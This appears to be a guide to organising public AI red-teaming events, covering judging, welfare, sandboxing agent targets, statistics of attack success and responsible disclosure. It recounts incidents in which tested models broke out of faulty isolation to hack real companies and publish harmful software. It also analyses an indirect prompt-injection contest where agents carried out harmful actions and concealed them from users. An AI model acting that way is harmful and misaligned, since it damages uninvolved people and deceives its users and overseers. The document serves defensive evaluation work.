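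Asking for fewer, better-documented submissions does not necessarily save time. If each of the 200 reports in 2024 had needed two 30-minute reviews, judging would have taken 25 person-days before anyone revised a report.

Submissions also arrive unevenly. Farley sent his last report ten minutes before the midnight deadline. An organiser can close submissions a few hours before the event ends, or let judges finish the following week and announce the prizes then. Judging afterwards is more accurate but spoils the closing ceremony.

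### Care for participants and judges

Participants at a red-teaming event expect some unpleasant output, but they may not expect the kind they get. During a trial for the 2023 challenge, a user made an innocent remark about their children's ages, and the model responded with a detailed story about a kidnapping. The organisers avoided common triggers for distress, and they also had to consider the many teenagers who attend DEF CON.

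AI Village had a therapist on call, but nobody asked for one, so it concluded that distress is probably not a concern with text models already on the market. This is weak evidence, because someone upset at a hacker conference may just leave, and the organisers do not seem to have asked people afterwards. Events that use images or video, or that recruit people because they have experienced abuse, need more caution.

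Participants should be able to see the categories before they sign up, skip any task without giving a reason and leave without losing their fee. The organiser can provide a quiet room and resend everyone a support contact a few days later, when some reactions first appear.

Judges may need more care than participants. In the plan above, a judge working eight hours a day without triage reads 96 submissions. Participants can drop a disturbing subject after ten minutes, but a judge assigned to hate speech reads the hate speech that all of them found. Judges should therefore rotate between categories, take scheduled breaks and have the same access to support as participants.

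Some outputs are dangerous to other people. Shea-Blymyer's first successful prompt in 2024 produced information about a biological attack. A participant who gets such an answer should stop, flag it and not copy it. The platform should move the exchange to a queue that only one or two named specialists can open, and the organiser should tell the model owner the same day. Judges should not test whether the instructions work. In 2024, judges sometimes had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, using whatever tools and knowledge they had. Naming a chemist in advance would have been safer.

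AI Village promised to publish everything immediately after the 2024 event, which made its judging easier to check, but it should have made an exception for such exchanges.

### Isolating targets that can act

Unlike a chatbot, which can only produce text, an agent with internet access can harm people who have nothing to do with the event. This happened several times during professional tests in 2026.

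Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run with an outside company, Irregular. The models had to break into invented computer systems to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that everything was a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test machines connected to the internet, and the models reached the real systems of three organisations.

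In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked that company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model that could not reach its target searched for others and broke into one. It stopped when it identified the target as a real company, whereas the model in the first test carried on after doing so.

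The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic only began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident involving Hugging Face. Of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic examined, six were involved in the incidents. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Organisers therefore can't rely on spot checks afterwards and have to test the connections before they start.

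Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that the model broke into another company's systems after Irregular's configuration accidentally gave it internet access. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed and denied that the model had escaped from a closed environment. One supplier's faulty setup can therefore affect several model owners, and several events if their organisers hire the same platform provider.

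Deliberately giving agents internet access is also risky. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests before resuming most of them in the autumn.

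The organiser of a public event has less control than these laboratories, because hundreds of strangers will be urging the target to misbehave. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. At a red-teaming event, however, participants are there to get the target to ignore its instructions. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The following checks do not depend on the target's cooperation:

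- Block all outgoing connections except those on a short list, and send the permitted ones through a gateway that staff can watch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US agencies recommended this in October 2026.
- Try to reach an outside address from the target's own machine, by every available route, and repeat the test after each change to the setup.
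- Check that no invented company, website or software package has a real namesake. Internet standards reserve some endings, such as "example" and "test", for this purpose.
- Replace e-mail, payment and file services with copies that lead nowhere.
- Give the target only the permissions its tasks need, with passwords that expire after the session.
- Plant decoys just outside the permitted area that alert staff if the target touches them.
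- Name one person on each shift who can switch the target off without asking anyone, and rehearse the shutdown.

Even careful isolation can fail. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown vulnerability that no inspection of the settings would have revealed. The organiser therefore needs live monitoring and a way to shut down quickly, even if every connection test succeeds. Before restarting the target after an incident, the organiser should check that the monitoring, the list of permitted connections and the shutdown still work.

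The organiser also needs a dated record of each session's network rules, target version and safeguards. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that customers demand such records from testing companies, along with a duty to notify them if a fault is later found in a setup they used. An organiser can put the same duty into its contract with the platform provider. If the provider finds a faulty connection three months after the event, the organiser can then work out which sessions used it and warn anyone the target may have reached. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

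## Interpreting, publishing and acting on the results

The number of accepted findings, which most people will want to know once judging is over, means little without the number of attempts. This is one reason outsiders can conclude so little from the 139 findings from CAMLIS.

Suppose red teamers make 5,000 attempts on one office assistant and succeed 50 times, then make 1,000 attempts on another and succeed 30 times. Attempts on the second assistant succeed three times as often (3% compared with 1%), even though the first has more successful attacks in total.

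A success rate adjusts only for the number of attempts. If students in short sessions made the 5,000 attempts on the first assistant, and professionals with a free week made the 1,000 on the second, the second may be safer. Severity also matters. If the first assistant's 50 successes were leaked salary files and the second's 30 were rude replies, few firms would choose the first. Ten of the 30 may also be the same attack with a different name in it.

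### A competition with 271,588 attempts

An agent that reads e-mails, web pages or code may follow instructions an attacker has hidden there as if they came from its user, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week competition in which 464 people tried this attack on 13 leading models. Gray Swan hosted the competition in late 2025, some months after its contest with 22 models, and worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers.

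The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use software tools, 15 for agents that write code and 8 for agents that operate a computer screen. Each scenario had an ordinary request from a user, a place where the participant could insert text, and a harmful action for the agent to carry out. In one, the user asked for help with urgent e-mails, and the participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and its final reply hid this from the user. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers took the pass mark of 7 from earlier contests and did not test it on this data.

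Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%, and broke every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, with 8.5% of about 19,600. The success rate against Gemini was 17 times the rate against Claude, but the number of successful attacks was roughly 28 times as high because Gemini also received more attempts.

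Claude's result looks worse when counted by scenario. Excluding a pilot round, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios (35%). A company choosing an agent needs this figure as well as the success rate, because an attacker may need only one method that works.

The success rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to request a verdict. They requested a verdict 67,634 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts. Dividing by the number of verdict requests instead would give an overall rate of 12.8%.

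The rates depend even more on what counts as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those cases. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in only 24% of those. If every harmful action had counted as a success, Gemini's rate would have been about eight times Claude's instead of 17 times. Telling the user about a harmful action is better than hiding it, but the damage, such as deleted data, remains.

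### How far the ranking can be trusted

The gap between the best and worst models is probably real. Participants saw random codenames, so they could not single out a supplier, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. However, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, making roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. Because so few people made most of the attempts, small differences are less reliable, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

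The models did not all take the same test either. Three could not process images and skipped the scenarios that needed them, and GPT-5.1 was added late. The organisers turned off the reasoning that many models do before answering, but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also asked suppliers to switch off any filters around the model, so the rates do not describe finished products. A newer contest tests something closer to real products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026, and the AI developer Reflection is now co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty against agents as suppliers deploy them.

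Readers should know that Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design, although the codenames and automated checks left little room for favouritism. Meta also helped develop the scenarios, and the open-weight models, including Meta's, were generally among the more vulnerable.

More capable models were not consistently safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Across all 13 models, the correlation between test score and attack success was −0.31, where −1 would mean that more capable models were always safer in exact proportion. With so few models, the 95% range runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data fit anything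 from a strong tendency for more capable models to be safer to a weak tendency for them to be less safe. CAISI concludes only that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of different models.

The 3.2% measures a different kind of attack from the 3.4% in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, so the similar figures don't show that agents had hardly improved. In the earlier contest, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes, a participant could play the user and talk an agent into breaking a rule over several turns. In the later one, participants could only plant text in material the agent read, and the agent had a single turn in which to act on it.

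After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models often worked on the others, but attacks that had worked on the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on resistant models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but differences in scenario difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only about a third of the scenarios, presumably those that were easier to attack, so the attacks that worked on it all came from scenarios where other models were probably weak too. Comparing attacks within the same scenarios would separate the two explanations. Either way, a finding about one product may be relevant to suppliers who were not at the event.

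### When nobody finds anything

One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teaming is like a rapid test for COVID-19. A positive result means you very likely have the problem, but a negative result doesn't rule it out.

Statistics can set a limit on what a negative result leaves open, provided that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose red teamers make 3,000 attempts to get a salary file out of the office assistant, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

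(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If the true success rate were higher than 0.1%, an event with 3,000 attempts would have more than a 95% chance of producing at least one success. When no attempt succeeds and the number of attempts is large, dividing three by that number gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker whose software makes 3,000 attempts a night would expect about three successes a night.

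In practice, attempts at an event are not independent. One person makes many of them, each usually a variation on the last. People at the same table talk to each other, and everyone has heard the same briefing. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were 60 ideas, each tried in 50 wordings that succeed or fail together. The event has then tested only 60 ideas, and the upper bound on the share that work is about 5%, fifty times higher than if all 3,000 attempts were independent. Most events probably fall between these extremes, and the organiser can estimate roughly where by grouping attempts by person and approach.

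Treating attempts by the same person as independent also makes positive results look too precise. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow appears to assume independence, although 50 people made most of the attempts and another 50 might have got quite different results. A better method is to draw participants at random from the data, keeping all of each person's attempts, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies.

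The upper bound also helps interpret scenarios in which a model never failed. Claude Opus 4.5 had 24 of these in the competition. If participants spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario received about 324, so the upper bound for each is roughly 0.9%, even if the attempts were independent. This is higher than the model's overall rate of 0.5%, so a clean record in any one of the 24 is weak evidence that the model is safer there than elsewhere.

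No calculation covers attacks that nobody tried, such as those in a language that none of the participants spoke.

### Why a contest rate is not a rate of harm

Contest participants try to cause failures, while most users are trying to get something done. Singh and colleagues warn against assuming that red-teaming data shows how often a model breaks its rules in normal use. An auditor they interviewed gave the example of a model that draws every nurse as a white woman. This is a flaw, but it matters less if nobody uses the model to draw nurses.

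Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even 0.5% is a serious risk because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But nearly all of those inputs contain no attack. (The post ends with an offer to demonstrate Gray Swan's security products.) A better estimate needs three numbers:

expected incidents = inputs × share that contain an attack × chance that the attack works

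If an agent reads 2,000 messages a day, one in 10,000 messages contains an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed, the firm should expect one incident every 1,000 days.

However, the 0.5% includes all the failed attempts participants made while looking for an attack that worked. A competent attacker would do that searching in private and could then send the successful version to thousands of people. When the organisers reran attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. At a 50% success rate, the firm in the example should expect an incident every ten days.

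The rates in Dziemian and colleagues' paper may well overstate the chance that an untested attack works, but they understate what a prepared attacker can do with a tested one. Dziemian and colleagues are therefore too reassuring when they call the rates an upper bound because participants had advantages that most attackers lack, such as seeing the whole conversation in advance. Nobody knows what share of real messages contain attacks, and a contest cannot measure this.

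### What a public report should contain

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting the results of red teaming. The table combines their questions for organisers with the problems above.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Targets | Exact version, settings and safeguards; test dates; anything the organiser switched off |
| Recruitment | How people heard of the event; how many applied, took part and submitted something; the share of activity from the most active |
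| Tasks | The rules, tasks and points; known risks that nobody tested |
| Attempts | Totals for each target and task, including failures; the definition of an attempt; time spent; the rule for removing duplicates |
| Judging | The criteria; who or what applied them; how often judges agreed; the results of appeals |
| Severity | The scale, and the number of findings at each level |
| Funding | Who paid, in money or in access; the total cost; each company's part in the design and the text |
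| Owners' replies | A dated answer to each accepted finding, or a note that none came |
| Withheld material | Its type and amount, the reason, and who holds it |

The rule for counting duplicates can change the totals considerably. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if its text was identical to an earlier one on the same model and scenario. An attack that differed by a single character counted as new, so the 8,648 successes represent fewer than 8,648 different weaknesses. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organiser can report both the number of successful attempts and the number of groups of nearly identical attacks.

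Results should list severity in a separate column because a success rate counts every success equally. In the competition, making an assistant mark an e-mail as read counted as much as making a coding agent insert a hidden security hole. A simple four-level scale could reflect how much damage the failure would cause and whether anyone could undo it. The organiser should rate severity separately from how easy the attack was, since a rare failure that wipes a company's records may still deserve attention before a common one that embarrasses the company.

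Organisers seldom report what they left out or what they spent. Feffer and colleagues argue that reports should name important risks that the testers knowingly did not examine. They also found that none of the six exercises they studied gave its full cost. The cost is easy to publish because it would not help attackers, and it would help other organisers decide whether they can afford an event.

### Publishing without helping attackers

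A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that more open reporting would do more good than any other change to red teaming, as long as it did not increase harm. But Singh and colleagues point out that a duty to publish can make organisations choose tests they expect to pass, or test less often. Announcing a weakness that has no fix can give attackers an advantage.

After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan released the scenarios and judging software publicly, so anyone can test a model with their own attacks. It gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and gave CAISI and the UK's institute everything. Gray Swan withholds part of the collection from developers because a model trained on the test attacks would do well on them without being safer against new ones.

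Gray Swan also published 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because they did not work on any of the closed models. Dziemian considers them safe to publish since they do not put proprietary systems at risk, but they still expose people who run Qwen3 VL, and nobody can fix the copies those people have already downloaded. An organiser who publishes working attacks on an open-weight model should at least warn its developer first and ask whether people are using the model for anything sensitive.

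Most readers do not need the text of an attack. For the office assistant, a useful description might be: "In 14 of 20 repeated tests, a document from outside the firm caused the assistant to show an employee a salary from a restricted file. The owner has since limited which files the assistant can open." Customers can see from this what could happen and how reliably the attack worked, and other suppliers can check for the same weakness. An attacker would learn that the weakness existed but would still have to work out the method.

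The organiser can release the material in stages:

1. Send the owner the full record of a serious finding on the day the judges accept it. If other suppliers' products probably share the weakness, give those suppliers enough detail to test for it.
2. Within about a month, publish the number of attempts and the general types of failure, without pointing to weaknesses that still work.
3. When the owner has repaired the fault or the agreed period has ended, publish each finding with the owner's reply.
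4. Give the exact attacks only to researchers who need them and can store them securely.

### From a finding to a fix

If the judges accept the finding about the salary file, the owner's staff first triage it by trying to reproduce the failure, deciding how urgent it is and making one person responsible for it. They need to repeat the attack several times because the model's answers vary.

The next step is measurement, which means looking for similar cases until a pattern appears. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that one example may be interesting, but nobody can base a policy on it and coworkers will push back. For the salary file, the staff would try other documents, other restricted files and other kinds of user. This takes time, and the same practitioner pointed out that whatever a company measures first delays work on everything else.

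Flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. One interviewee said the comparison with cybersecurity "completely falls flat" because no update fixes a model for good. Another said that the solution is often to change the system around the model. The owner of the office assistant could train the model to ignore suspicious documents, but a new wording might get through. It would be safer to let the assistant open only files that the employee asking the question may open. A document could still fool the model, but the model would have no salary file to reveal. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this kind of protection, which limits what an agent can do and keeps untrusted text from controlling it.

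The people who understand the problem cannot always make such a change. A developer who trains models told Singh and colleagues that she can alter a model's data and objectives but cannot control how customers use it. If the assistant's maker buys its model from another company, the organiser should send the finding to both companies.

A fix can also cause new failures. Some image generators showed mostly one kind of person when users asked for a doctor, so developers added varied demographic descriptions to users' requests. Singh and colleagues link this method to the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers.

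The owner therefore has to retest, preferably with someone from outside. If an attack used to work half the time, one failed attempt is very weak evidence of a fix, but five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time without one. The tester should also try new attacks on the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. The tester should then check that the assistant still answers legitimate questions about pay.

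### Evidence that fixes follow

In interviews conducted mostly in 2023, Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told the outside testers they hired what had changed as a result of their work. Practice may have improved since. Those testers could contact the company directly, so participants at a public event are even less likely to find out, unless the organiser asks on everyone's behalf.

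Of the events described here, the 2024 DEF CON challenge led to the most clearly documented changes, but these were to OLMo's model card and did not remove the model's weaknesses. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent went further, but they followed private testing by government institutes.

The 2025 competition could lead to repairs because Gray Swan gave developers attack data for training their defences. In a promising result, when the organisers reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the competition. The comparison is slightly biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, since 344 of the 2,679 attacks were included because they had worked on it. But even if all 344 worked again, the other attacks would have succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro about 37% of the time, so the improvement is real for these attacks. The result is not evidence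 that the competition caused the improvement, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways and nobody had tailored the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

Organisers can produce better evidence by tracking each finding after the event and publishing an update, perhaps six months later. Suppose judges accepted 40 findings. The model owners say they have fixed 18, and an outside tester has checked 12 of those fixes and found that nine worked. The owners could announce that they have fixed 45% of the findings, but the tester has confirmed fixes for only 22.5%. The update should give both figures and list the 22 findings for which no owner has claimed a fix.
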